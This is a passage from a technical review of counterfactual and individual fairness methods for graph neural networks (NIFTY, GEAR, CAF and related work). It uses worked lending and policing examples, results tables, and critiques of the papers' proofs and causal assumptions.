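$$P(\hat{y}_{s\leftarrow 0}(b)=1 \mid x, s) = P(\hat{y}_{s\leftarrow 1}(b)=1 \mid x, s)$$

where $\hat{y}_{s\leftarrow 0}(b)$ is the prediction after setting the group to 0.

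Suppose a credit bureau overlooks some payments by people in group 1, so their repayment marks are 2 points too low. The recorded mark is $x = b - 2s$, and only the deserved mark $b$ affects repayment. An applicant in group 1 has a mark of 4 and deserves a 6. The lender approves scores of 5 or above.

| Score | Actual record (group 1, mark 4) | Only the group changes (group 0, mark 4) | The mark changes too (group 0, mark 6) |
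|---|---|---|---|
| Mark alone | 4, refuse | 4, refuse | 6, approve |
| Mark, plus 2 for group 1 | 6, approve | 4, refuse | 6, approve |

The score based on the mark alone is counterfactually unfair, because the applicant would have received the loan as a member of group 0. The score that uses the group is fair, because the 2 extra points cancel the bureau's error. Kusner and colleagues proved more generally that, in linear models of this kind, a predictor fitted without the attribute is unfair and one fitted with it is fair.

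Even a perfectly accurate model can violate counterfactual fairness. If prejudiced employers refuse to hire people from one group, and those people then default because they have no income, group membership is a cause of default. A model that predicts every default correctly is then counterfactually unfair, although its equal opportunity gap is zero.

Kusner and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness on data from 21,790 US law students, assuming that an unobserved factor, knowledge, affects grades and test scores. Under that causal model, a predictor that didn't use race or sex still gave different predictions when race changed. A predictor based only on estimated knowledge was counterfactually fair, but its typical error in predicting first-year grades was slightly larger than the first predictor's (0.929 compared with 0.894). These results depend on the causal model's equations, and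 Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data and that even experiments can't always distinguish them.

### Changing the attribute and nothing else

Agarwal and colleagues use a narrower definition that needs no causal model. Let $\text{ENC}(v)$ be the vector that a GNN computes for person $v$, and $\tilde{v}^s$ the same person with the recorded attribute flipped and everything else unchanged. The GNN is fair by this definition if

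$$\text{ENC}(v) = \text{ENC}(\tilde{v}^s)$$

for everyone. They measure violations with the flip rate, the percentage of test nodes whose prediction changes when the recorded attribute is flipped.

In the credit-bureau example, the flip test corresponds to the middle column. It reverses both verdicts, passing the score that repeats the bureau's error and failing the one that corrects it.

The narrower definition matches the causal one only if the attribute affects neither the other features nor the links. In *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) doubt this assumption because race can influence where people live and whom they know. They also object that the definition ignores the attributes of a person's neighbours. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) adds that flipping the attribute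 can create people who could not exist. For example, if a similarity graph includes gender in its distance and its rule never links a man to a woman, flipping one man's gender produces a woman whose neighbours are all men, which the rule forbids.

One alternative is to compare each applicant with a real person from the other group. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, matches people on the financial features that should determine creditworthiness. It doesn't claim that the match shows what the applicant would have been like in the other group.

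A high flip rate proves that a model uses the recorded attribute, but it doesn't show who benefits. Suppose flipping gender changes the decision for 20 of 100 applicants. All 20 might get the loan only as men, or 10 might get it only as men and 10 only as women. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) also calculates the total effect, which is the difference in the rate of positive predictions between setting everyone to one group and setting everyone to the other. It would be 20 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) counts changes from refusal to approval separately from changes in the other direction. Calculating those rates for each group would show which group the model favours.

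### Similar people, similar treatment

Individual fairness compares different people instead of two versions of one person. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require similar people to have similar chances of each outcome. If $M(x)$ is the probability that the lender approves person $x$, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two people on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

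$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

For the six applicants in the first example, let the distance between any two be the difference between their marks, divided by 10. B has a 6 and E has a 4, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 20 percentage points. A lender with a fixed cut-off of 5 breaks the rule because it always approves B and always refuses E. A lender obeys the rule if it approves each applicant with a probability equal to their mark divided by 10.

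Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest parity gap this rule permits is the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which EDITS is designed to reduce. For the six applicants, the distance between the groups' marks is 1.33 points, so an individually fair lender could have a parity gap of up to 13.3 percentage points.

Individual and counterfactual fairness can conflict. In the credit-bureau example, two applicants with marks of 4 are identical to a lender that measures distance by marks, so individual fairness requires the lender to treat them the same even if they belong to different groups. But a lender using the counterfactually fair score approves the applicant from group 1 and refuses the one from group 0.

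On a graph, the links themselves can define who is similar. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, measure individual unfairness with a formula adapted from an earlier method called InFoRM:

$$\text{Bias} = \sum_i \sum_j S_{ij}\,\lVert \hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j \rVert^2$$

$S_{ij}$ is the similarity between people $i$ and $j$, and $\hat{y}$ here is a person's vector or score. The next table applies the formula to the six applicants, with a similarity of 1 for linked pairs and 0 for all others.

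| Model | Individual bias | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Own mark only | 52.0 | 33.3 |
| One layer | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| Two layers | 3.1 | 100 |

The two-layer model is by far the fairest on this measure, although it approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Averaging over neighbours makes linked people's scores more alike, which improves fairness if fairness is judged by the graph, but it can also cause unequal outcomes between groups.

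A similarity graph is a sensible standard only if the distance used to build it reflects what should matter for the decision. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be open to public debate. The distances used to build the German, Recidivism and Credit graphs had no such scrutiny. If the Recidivism distance included race, two defendants who differ only in race count as less similar than two of the same race, and the model can treat them differently and still meet the standard.

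### How NIFTY works

Agarwal and colleagues' method, NIFTY, trains a GNN to produce nearly the same vector for a person before and after a flip. The name is short for "unifying fairness and stability", because the method treats a flipped attribute much like random noise, as a change that should barely affect the result. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Divide the GNN's weights for people's own vectors by a number that limits how much they can magnify a change.
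2. Make a noisy copy of the graph. Each feature except the sensitive attribute has a 10% chance of receiving random noise, and each link has a 0.1% chance of disappearing.
3. Make a counterfactual copy by flipping the sensitive attribute.
4. Compute everyone's vectors from the original graph and the copies, using the same GNN.
5. Adjust the weights to predict the labels and to make each person's vectors more alike.

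For a vector $z$ from the original graph and $\tilde{z}$ from a copy, the similarity loss is

$$L_s = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(D(t(z), \text{sg}(\tilde{z})) + D(t(\tilde{z}), \text{sg}(z))\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors. The function $t$ is a small layer trained to turn one vector into the other, and $\text{sg}$ holds one vector fixed while training adjusts the other. The full objective is $(1-\lambda)L_c + \lambda L_s$, where $L_c$ is the error in predicting the labels. Agarwal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6, but setting it to just 0.1 still cut the flip rate by 94% for a GIN on the German graph.

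A similarity loss of zero doesn't guarantee identical decisions, because cosine distance doesn't depend on vector length. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have the same direction, so the loss is zero if $t$ leaves them unchanged. But a classifier that approves vectors whose entries sum to more than 4 would refuse the first and approve the second.

The first step of the method, weight normalisation, applies to a layer of the form

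$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\frac{W_a}{\lVert W_a\rVert}\,h_v^{(k-1)} + W_n\sum_{u\in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

$W_a$ contains the weights for the person's own vector and $W_n$ those for the neighbours. $\lVert W_a\rVert$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W_a$ can lengthen a vector. After the division, a change in the person's own vector can't grow as it passes through $W_a$.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the two parts separately with a GCN on the Recidivism graph.

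| | AUROC | Flip rate | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Normalisation only | 80.0 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Similarity loss only | 84.8 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Both | 81.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The similarity loss reduced both measures of unfairness more than normalisation did, and it lowered AUROC less. Combining the two methods halved the flip rate again but lowered AUROC by another 3.4 points.

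### Two problems in the proofs

Agarwal and colleagues give an upper limit on how far a flip can move a person's vector:

$$\lVert \text{ENC}(\tilde{v}^s) - \text{ENC}(v)\rVert \le \prod_{k=1}^{K}\lVert W_a^{(k)}\rVert$$

With normalised weights, every factor on the right side of the bound is 1, so flipping the attribute can move the vector by at most 1. The paper's definition of fairness requires the vector not to move at all, and the theorem doesn't limit how much the classifier's output can change when the vector moves by 1.

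A layer's output depends on the person's own vector and on the sum of the neighbours' vectors. The proof also omits changes in that sum, on the grounds that links rarely disappear from the copies, but a rare change can still be large. Someone with 44 links loses at least one in about 4% of copies, and each lost link removes a neighbour's entire vector from the sum.

For flips, the neighbour term really is zero if the GNN has one layer and only one person's attribute changes. The experiments used one layer, but the theorem covers any number of layers. Suppose a GNN has two layers, every weight is 1, and a person has ten neighbours. Flipping the person's attribute changes their own first-layer value by 1 and each neighbour's by 1, because the person is their neighbour. The second layer adds these up to a change of 11, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 1.

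According to Ma and colleagues, NIFTY's counterfactual copies flip everyone's attribute together. This can break the limit even with one layer. For example, if someone in group 1 has eight neighbours in group 1 and two in group 0, their own value falls by 1 and their neighbours' total falls from 8 to 2, a combined change of 7.

The second problem is in the proof of Proposition 1, which states that a classifier using counterfactually fair vectors is also counterfactually fair. Under the flip definition, this follows directly because identical vectors give identical predictions. Agarwal and colleagues instead treat fair vectors as statistically independent of the attribute, so that $I(s;z)=0$, and conclude that $I(s;\hat{y})=0$. If that were right, every model with fair vectors would have a parity gap of zero.

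Predictions that don't change when the sensitive attribute is flipped can still be statistically dependent on it. In the credit-bureau example, the score based on the mark alone never changes when the group is flipped, yet people in group 1 score 2 points lower than equally reliable people in the other group. Similarly, in NIFTY's own results for GraphSAGE on the German graph, no prediction changed after a flip in any of five runs, but the parity gap was 6.1 points.

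The causal definition is more closely related to parity than the flip test is. Kusner and colleagues proved that it implies parity under certain conditions, including that the record and the group together determine the relevant background factors exactly. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two are basically equivalent, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that conclusion. Either way, the argument doesn't extend to the flip test, because the test leaves the attribute's effects on the rest of the record in place.

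### When the flip rate and the group gaps disagree

Agarwal and colleagues applied NIFTY to five kinds of GNN on each graph. The table shows three of them, with the ordinary GNN first and NIFTY second.

| Graph | GNN | Flip rate | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 21.4 → 1.1 | 41.9 → 15.1 | 31.1 → 12.6 | 74.0 → 70.3 |
| German | GIN | 8.4 → 0.1 | 14.9 → 4.4 | 8.3 → 2.8 | 72.7 → 69.5 |
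| German | GraphSAGE | 8.4 → 0.0 | 23.8 → 6.1 | 15.1 → 6.3 | 74.5 → 70.5 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 9.0 → 0.8 | 8.5 → 3.2 | 5.9 → 3.0 | 86.5 → 81.4 |
| Recidivism | GIN | 12.4 → 1.1 | 9.9 → 6.6 | 6.8 → 5.2 | 81.3 → 84.3 |
| Recidivism | GraphSAGE | 6.4 → 0.5 | 1.8 → 6.4 | 2.2 → 5.2 | 91.3 → 92.4 |
| Credit | GCN | 2.0 → 0.6 | 10.8 → 12.4 | 8.7 → 10.1 | 73.0 → 71.9 |
| Credit | GIN | 14.9 → 0.6 | 13.5 → 4.9 | 11.2 → 4.6 | 73.7 → 71.3 |
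| Credit | GraphSAGE | 12.0 → 0.4 | 15.7 → 12.7 | 13.5 → 9.9 | 75.2 → 73.3 |

The flip rate fell in all 15 combinations and the parity gap fell in 13. The two measures agree well on the German graph. The ordinary GCN's prediction changed for more than a fifth of clients when their recorded gender was flipped, so the model was using that column. NIFTY reduced both the reliance on gender and the parity gap.

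Approving nearly everyone would also lower both numbers. In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.2%, an F1 of 83.2 and an AUROC of 50 for NIFTY on the German graph. These are exactly the scores of a model that approves every client when 71.2% of the test cases are good risks. Its parity gap is zero, and it has perfect consistency, a measure of individual fairness that compares each person's prediction with the average for their nearest neighbours (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*). Agarwal and colleagues' version ranked clients better than chance, so different training choices probably led to different models.

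The measures diverge most for GraphSAGE on Recidivism, where the flip rate fell from 6.4% to 0.5% but the parity gap rose from 1.8 points to 6.4. The ordinary model may have used race to offset racial differences in the other features, as the second score in the credit-bureau example does. If so, removing the direct use of race would let those differences widen the gap. Better prediction could also explain part of the rise, since the gap in the true labels is 7.5 points, but it wouldn't explain why the equal opportunity gap more than doubled.

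On Credit, a model can have a flip rate near zero and still have a large parity gap. With JK as the GNN, only 0.02% of NIFTY's predictions changed when age was flipped, but the parity gap was 11.8 points, about twice the gap in the true labels. Caldart, Pasa and colleagues (2022), in *Biased Edge Dropout in NIFTY for Fair Graph Representation Learning*, found the same pattern when they reran NIFTY with a GCN. They then made NIFTY drop more links within groups, as FairDrop does. The flip rate fell from 0.78% to 0.08%, but the parity gap fell only from 12.7 to 11.7 points.

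Their German results differ more from the originals. NIFTY's parity gap was 2.2 points after 2,500 rounds of training instead of 1,000, and with 1% of links dropped instead of 0.1%. Agarwal and colleagues reported a gap of 15.1 points.

The flip rate also depends on how many people are close to the cut-off, where any small change can alter a decision. On Recidivism, random noise in the features changed 22.0% of the ordinary GCN's predictions, more than twice as many as flipping race did. On German, noise changed 11.8%, about half as many as flipping recorded gender did.

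NIFTY's flip rates don't always stay low when features and links change along with the attribute. Ma and colleagues tested this on an artificial graph with a known causal model, where 20.8% of predictions changed for NIFTY with a GCN, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary GCN. On Recidivism, where they had to assume a causal model, NIFTY lowered the share from 13.2% to 3.1%.

### A model that never receives the attribute

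If a model doesn't use the attribute column, flipping the column can't change its predictions, so the flip rate is always zero. The two-layer model of six applicants uses only marks and links, so swapping the recorded groups leaves all six scores unchanged, even though both group gaps are 100 points. The gaps come from the neighbours' marks, which the flip doesn't change.

Agarwal and colleagues compared NIFTY with FairGNN, which doesn't take the attribute as an input, so they listed FairGNN's flip rate as not applicable instead of zero. A zero would have looked better than NIFTY's 1.1% on the German graph, although FairGNN had the larger parity gap there in their tests, at 38.1 points compared with NIFTY's 15.1.

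A lender could therefore get a perfect flip rate by deleting the attribute column, so deletion is the natural baseline for NIFTY. A masking experiment by Wang and colleagues approximates this baseline. Their GCN, trained without the attribute and its three closest proxies, had parity gaps of 11.4 points on German and 12.0 on Credit, compared with 15.1 and 12.4 for NIFTY. These figures come from separate experiments, so the differences may mean little, but they provide no evidence that training for invariance narrows the gap more than leaving the columns out.

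A model can also ignore a person's own attribute and use the neighbours' attributes instead. GraphSAGE could do this because it has separate weights for the two. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than half of their neighbours in group 0. If everyone has ten neighbours, and each neighbour independently has an 80% chance of being in that person's group, the lender approves 97% of group 0 and under 1% of group 1. Flipping one applicant's attribute at a time never changes that applicant's decision, so the flip rate is zero. Flipping everyone's attribute at once changes about 97% of decisions. A flip rate for a GNN is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state whose attributes they flipped.

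## Counterfactuals in which features and links change too

If a Black defendant had been White, police might have stopped him less often, and his record and contacts might have been different. The flip test leaves out such differences. Ma and colleagues designed a stricter definition of fairness that includes them, and a method called GEAR to meet it.

Both start from a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to their effects. Arrows lead from a person's sensitive attribute to their other features, their links and their label, and from the neighbours' attributes to the person's label. No arrow leads to the sensitive attribute, on the assumption that nothing else in the model influences it.

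### One defendant in five versions

Suppose a court's graph links people arrested together, and heavier policing adds two arrests to the record of everyone in group 1. A defendant in group 1 has 4 recorded arrests. He is linked to two people in group 1, with 5 and 4 arrests, and to one in group 0, with 3. A one-layer model averages all four numbers and rates anyone whose average is above 3 as high-risk.

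| What changes | His arrests | Neighbours' arrests | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 5, 4, 3 | 4.0 | High |
| His recorded group | 4 | 5, 4, 3 | 4.0 | High |
| His group and arrests | 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 3.5 | High |
| His group, arrests and links | 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 | Low |
| Only his neighbours' groups and arrests | 4 | 3, 2, 3 | 3.0 | Low |

In the fourth row, he has two different associates, both in group 0. In the last row, he is still in group 1, but all his neighbours are in group 0. The model passes the flip test because it doesn't use the recorded group as an input, but his rating still depends on both his own race and his neighbours'.

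Ma and colleagues' definition, graph counterfactual fairness, rules out both kinds of dependence. Let $z_i$ be the vector a GNN computes for person $i$, $X$ everyone's features and $A$ the links. The GNN is fair if, for every person,

$$P\big((z_i)_{S\leftarrow s'} \mid X, A\big) = P\big((z_i)_{S\leftarrow s''} \mid X, A\big)$$

where $s'$ and $s''$ are any two ways of assigning groups to everyone in the graph. After each assignment, the features and links also take the values they would have had. A graph of $n$ people has $2^n$ assignments, so nobody can check them all.

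### How GEAR generates counterfactuals

GEAR has four steps:

1. Cut out a small subgraph for each person. It contains the person and the 19 others with the highest personalised PageRank, a measure of how closely the links connect two people.
2. Train a generator on these subgraphs. An encoder turns each record into a hidden vector, and a decoder rebuilds the features and links from the hidden vectors and the sensitive attributes. An adversary pushes the encoder to keep the attributes out of the hidden vectors.
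3. Change some attributes and run the decoder again. One version flips the central person's attribute. Others assign random attributes to the neighbours.
4. Train a GNN to predict the label and to give the central person the same vector in the original and generated subgraphs.

The loss in the last step is

$$L = L_p + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\Big[(1-\lambda_s)\,d(z_i,\bar z_i) + \lambda_s\,d(z_i,\underline z_i)\Big] + \mu\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

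$L_p$ is the error in predicting labels, and $d$ is a distance between vectors. The vector $\bar z_i$ comes from the subgraph with the person's own attribute flipped, and $\underline z_i$ comes from the subgraphs with the neighbours' attributes changed. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. Ma and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 and $\lambda_s$ to 0.4.

The second and third steps follow Kusner and colleagues' procedure of inferring the background factors, changing the group and recomputing the record. Here, however, a neural network has to learn the equations without true counterfactuals to train on. If a hidden vector still contains the person's race, the decoder can rebuild the original record even when given a different race. The counterfactual is then almost a copy of the original, so the GNN can treat the two alike without becoming any fairer.

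GEAR's adversary is a limited safeguard against this because it predicts only which of four ranges contains the subgraph's average attribute. In a subgraph of 20 people, changing one person's attribute moves that average by 5 percentage points, which often leaves it in the same range.

### What the generated counterfactuals add

Ma and colleagues tested GEAR on the Recidivism graph, a sparse version of Credit and an artificial graph with a known causal model. They assigned 0%, 50% or 100% of people to group 1, recomputed the features and links, and counted how many predictions changed.

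| Percentage of predictions that change | Artificial | Recidivism | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GraphSAGE | 17.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 14.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GEAR without counterfactuals | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| GEAR with simple flips | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Full GEAR | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Full GEAR has the lowest figure on every graph, but replacing the generator with simple flips raises it by only 0.3 or 0.4 points. Most of the improvement over GraphSAGE therefore came from using small subgraphs and from the flips that Ma and colleagues criticise.

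The group gaps changed less. On Recidivism, GEAR had a parity gap of 5.8 points and an AUROC of 89.6, compared with 8.6 points and 90.5 for GraphSAGE. On Credit, the gaps were 10.4 and 10.9 points, respectively. On the artificial graph, FairGNN had a parity gap of only 4.2 points, but 67.8% of its predictions changed in the counterfactuals.

For the two real datasets, the test itself depends on an assumed causal model. Ma and colleagues computed each person's counterfactual features as

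$$x_i^{CF} = x_i + \mathbb{E}[X \mid s = 1-s_i] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid s = s_i]$$

which moves everyone by the difference between the group averages. If Black defendants averaged three prior offences and White defendants two, every Black defendant would have one fewer as a White person. Someone with no prior offences would then have −1. The formula also treats the whole average difference as an effect of race.

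### CAF: look for a real person instead

In *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that flipped and generated counterfactuals may describe people who could not exist. Their method, CAF, searches the data for real people to use as counterfactuals. If a woman gets a low credit score, CAF looks for similar men with the same label.

CAF's causal diagram divides a person's hidden characteristics into environment, which the sensitive attribute determines, and content, which determines the label. Together they produce the observed record and links. For example, a sparse credit record could reflect youth (environment) or past trouble with debt (content). A model given only this record can't easily separate the two, so it may penalise people for being young.

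To separate the two parts, CAF splits each person's vector into a content half $c$ and an environment half $e$:

1. Train an ordinary GNN on the known labels and use it to predict the missing ones.
2. For each person, find the ten nearest people with the same label and a different attribute, and the ten nearest with a different label and the same attribute. Distance here means distance between vectors.
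3. Train the GNN so that the person's content half resembles those of the first ten, and the environment half resembles those of the second ten.
4. Predict the label from the content half alone. Update the matches every ten rounds.

Apart from constant factors, the loss for the third step averages

$$\text{dis}(c_i, c_j) + \text{dis}(e_i, e_k) + \gamma\,|\cos(c_i, e_i)|$$

over each person's matches, where $j$ has the same label and $k$ the same attribute. The last term makes the two halves perpendicular. That doesn't make them independent, since perpendicular vectors can both reveal the group. CAF also requires the two halves together to predict who is linked to whom, so that training can't satisfy the other terms by discarding most of the information.

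The six applicants from the first example show why the label matters. E is in group 1, has a mark of 4 and will repay. The closest mark in group 0 is C's 3, but C will default. If distances between vectors follow the marks, CAF would match E with B, who has a 6 and will also repay. Making E's content resemble B's favours approving E, whereas making it resemble C's would favour refusal.

### CAF's results and a later rerun

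*Homophily-aware Supervised Contrastive Counterfactual Augmented Fair Graph Neural Network* (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and colleagues, 2026) tests CAF again and extends it. The table gives ordinary GraphSAGE first and CAF second.

| Graph | Experiment | AUROC | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Original | 74.5 → 71.9 | 23.8 → 6.6 | 15.1 → 1.6 |
| German | 2026 rerun | 65.8 → 61.9 | 7.1 → 4.5 | 6.3 → 6.2 |
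| Recidivism | Original | 90.5 → 91.4 | 8.6 → 2.3 | 3.9 → 1.2 |
| Recidivism | 2026 rerun | 88.5 → 91.8 | 6.7 → 6.4 | 5.5 → 2.1 |
| Credit | Original | 75.6 → 73.4 | 10.9 → 8.6 | 9.4 → 6.9 |
| Credit | 2026 rerun | 75.6 → 73.5 | 6.4 → 5.0 | 4.9 → 4.7 |

CAF narrowed every gap in both experiments, but usually by much less in the rerun, where every method used the same five splits of the data. The original experiment may not have tested every method under the same conditions. Its GraphSAGE results match those published by Agarwal and colleagues for German and by Ma and colleagues for the other two graphs, which suggests that Guo and colleagues copied them. For Credit, Ma and colleagues used a sparse version of the graph and Guo and colleagues list the dense one, so the results with and without CAF may come from different graphs.

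On Recidivism, the rerun's parity gap hardly moved while the equal opportunity gap more than halved. CAF's design helps explain this. It makes people with the same label look alike across groups, which equalises error rates but not approval rates. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the parity gap is

$$\Delta_{SP} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{gap in the true labels}$$

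At CAF's accuracy in the rerun, TPR − FPR is about 0.71. Multiplying this by the 7.5-point gap in the labels gives a parity gap of 5.3 points, close to the measured 6.4. A more accurate model of this kind would have a larger parity gap.

Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues also plotted the two halves of CAF's vectors for the German graph. The environment half didn't separate the recorded genders well, and the content half seemed to retain some information about them. Such plots compress many dimensions into two, so training a classifier to predict gender from the content half would be a better test.

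Their extension, HSCCAF, first deletes every link between people of the same group whose predicted labels differ, then adds two terms to the loss to separate the halves more firmly. Its parity gaps were 2.9 points on German, 5.6 on Recidivism and 2.9 on Credit. Without the deletions, the gap was 6.9 points on Credit but slightly smaller on Recidivism, where the links are almost balanced by race.

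### A test with known counterfactuals

Real data never contain the same person in both groups, so Guo and colleagues also built an artificial graph of 2,000 people. They drew each person's group and label independently, then generated content from the label and environment from the group. They mixed the two to produce the features, and linked people with similar hidden characteristics. To get a true counterfactual, they changed the groups and repeated the process with the same random numbers.

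When everyone's group changed, 11.8% of GraphSAGE's predictions changed, compared with 7.1% of CAF's. CAF's figure rose to 10.4% without the loss that uses the matches, and to 9.7% when CAF could search only the training cases. The full version of CAF also produced counterfactual vectors closer to the true ones than NIFTY's or GEAR's.

The test favours CAF because the data follow CAF's own causal diagram. In these data, changing the group never changes the label, so looking for a counterfactual with the same label is always correct. Similarly, GEAR did best on Ma and colleagues' artificial graph, which followed their own diagram. Even with this advantage, CAF left about one prediction in 14 dependent on the groups.

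### Other searches for real counterfactuals

Later methods try to correct the neighbourhoods and labels that guide the search for counterfactuals. In *Toward fair graph neural networks via real counterfactual samples*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduce RFCGNN+, which combines real counterfactuals with measures against biased labels and a fairer form of message passing. In *Advancing Graph Counterfactual Fairness Through Fair Representation Learning*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2024) object that RFCGNN, an earlier version of RFCGNN+, can discard useful information merely because it correlates with the sensitive attribute. Their method, FDGNN, isolates the part of each vector related to the attribute and tries to remove only the attribute itself from that part.

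FDGNN also balances the subgraph around each person before searching for matches. Like GEAR, it selects neighbours by a random walk, but the walk is equally likely to move to either group. If someone has eight neighbours in their own group and two in the other, an ordinary walk has a 10% chance of moving to each neighbour. The balanced walk has a 6.25% chance of moving to each of the eight and a 25% chance of moving to each of the two. The balanced walk can't balance a neighbourhood that contains only one group.

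These searches require knowing everyone's sensitive attribute. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* replaces it with several inferred attributes, looks for real counterfactuals for each, and adjusts the attributes' weights during training. As with other inferred attributes, the matches are useful only if the inferred groups correspond to the real ones.

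Fair-ICD, the method in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, looks for counterfactuals of the neighbours instead. It keeps links between people in different groups. Where a link joins two people in the same group, it replaces the neighbour with the person in the other group who has the most similar features. Then, much like FairSIN, it adds an MLP's estimate of the new neighbours' average features to the person's own features and trains an adversary to detect the sensitive attribute.

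In the smaller Pokec sample, the replacements increased people's average number of neighbours in the other region from 0.73 to 8.13, out of about 16.5. The number of people with no such neighbours fell from 46,134 to 8,183. With a GCN, the parity gap fell from 3.8 points to 0.7, and accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.1%. The experiments measured only accuracy and group gaps, so they don't show whether any individual's prediction would have stayed the same if their region had changed.

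Fair-ICD has no published results on the German, Recidivism or Credit graphs. Its replacement neighbours might have little effect on these graphs, because each would probably resemble the neighbour it replaced.

### Can anyone check the causal model?

Many causal models fit the same data, so good predictions can't show that GEAR or CAF has the right one. Ma and colleagues respond that they tried several models on the real graphs and got generally consistent results. This is some reassurance, but they published results for only one model, and all the models could be wrong in the same way.

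Guo and colleagues argue that searching for real people avoids assumptions about how the sensitive attribute shapes the graph. But they still have to assume that the nearest match has the same background factors. A man with the same credit history as a woman may have had a harder or easier time building it than she did, so he isn't necessarily what she would have been as a man.

CAF's diagram has no open path between the sensitive attribute and the true label, which implies that the two are statistically independent. This part of the diagram can be tested, and the two are not independent in the standard graphs. Chance can't plausibly explain the label gaps in the two larger datasets. CAF may still reduce unfairness in practice, but its causal justification doesn't fit the data that Guo and colleagues used to test it.

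The case for causal models is that group gaps alone can mislead. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) gives Simpson's paradox as an example of what correlations can miss. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applications for small loans and 40% for large ones, regardless of group. If 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 ask for small loans, the approval rates are 72% and 48%. The parity gap is 24 points even though the lender treats the groups identically within each loan size. Whether this is unfair depends partly on why group 1 needs larger loans, which can't be determined from the approval rates.

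### Biased labels and biased records

Matching people by label assumes that the labels are right. Suppose E would have repaid, but the data wrongly record a default. CAF would then match E with C, a real defaulter, and training would make the model represent the two similarly. In criminal justice, if the labels are based on arrests, CAF could match someone police arrested unjustly with someone who committed a crime.

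FDGNN is meant to correct biased labels, yet it also requires a counterfactual to have the same label. CAF predicts the missing labels with an ordinary GNN, which adds another source of error because any unfairness in those predictions affects the matches.

Fair-ICD avoids biased labels by matching on features alone, but features can be biased too. In the credit-bureau example, members of group 1 had marks 2 points too low, so matching by mark would pair someone who deserves a 6 with someone who deserves a 4. Matching by label can correct for this if the labels are sound. If unequal policing has distorted both features and labels, neither approach finds the right person.

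### What would it mean to change someone's race?

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether race can be set to a different value the way a loan amount can. If the change happens at birth, the person's whole life could be different, and it is unclear what makes the two versions the same person. If it happens when the lender opens the application, only the lender's perception changes, which is equivalent to flipping race and leaving the features and links as they were.

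A deeper objection is that race isn't separate from its supposed effects. If being Black in a particular society partly consists of how police, employers and neighbours treat a person, a model can't change race and then calculate that treatment as a consequence. One reply is to study narrower changes, such as changing only the name on otherwise identical applications sent to lenders. That intervention is clearly defined, but it measures only discrimination based on perceived race, not how earlier discrimination shaped the application.

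GEAR's assumption that nothing influences the sensitive attribute is also doubtful for race. Ancestry influences both a person's race and the wealth and neighbourhood they inherit, so differences between racial groups' average records can't all be effects of a person's own race.

The problem varies with the attribute. A 24-year-old cardholder will eventually be 26, so it is easy to imagine them in a different age group, although they would normally have a longer credit history by then. In the German graph, the recorded genders don't correspond to men and women, so a counterfactual changes a code with no clear meaning.

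### Links computed from features

In the example of the defendant, race affected whom he knew. In a similarity graph, a rule creates the links from people's records, so the correct counterfactual links are the ones that the same rule produces from the changed record. The causal diagram needs an arrow directly from race to the links only if the rule used race directly.

Suppose a rule links any two of the six applicants whose marks differ by at most 1. E has a mark of 4 and is linked only to C, and a one-layer average gives E a score of 3.5. If the bureau corrected E's mark to 6, E would lose the link to C and gain links to B and D, and E's score would rise to 6.33. C's score would fall from 3.0 to 2.5, although nothing in C's record had changed. Correcting one person's record can therefore change other people's predictions, even when no one influences anyone else.

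Ma and colleagues didn't reuse the original rule in their test on real data. They gave two people a link with probability

$$P(A^{CF}_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(\cos(x_i^{CF}, x_j^{CF}) + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^{CF}=s_j^{CF}]\big)$$

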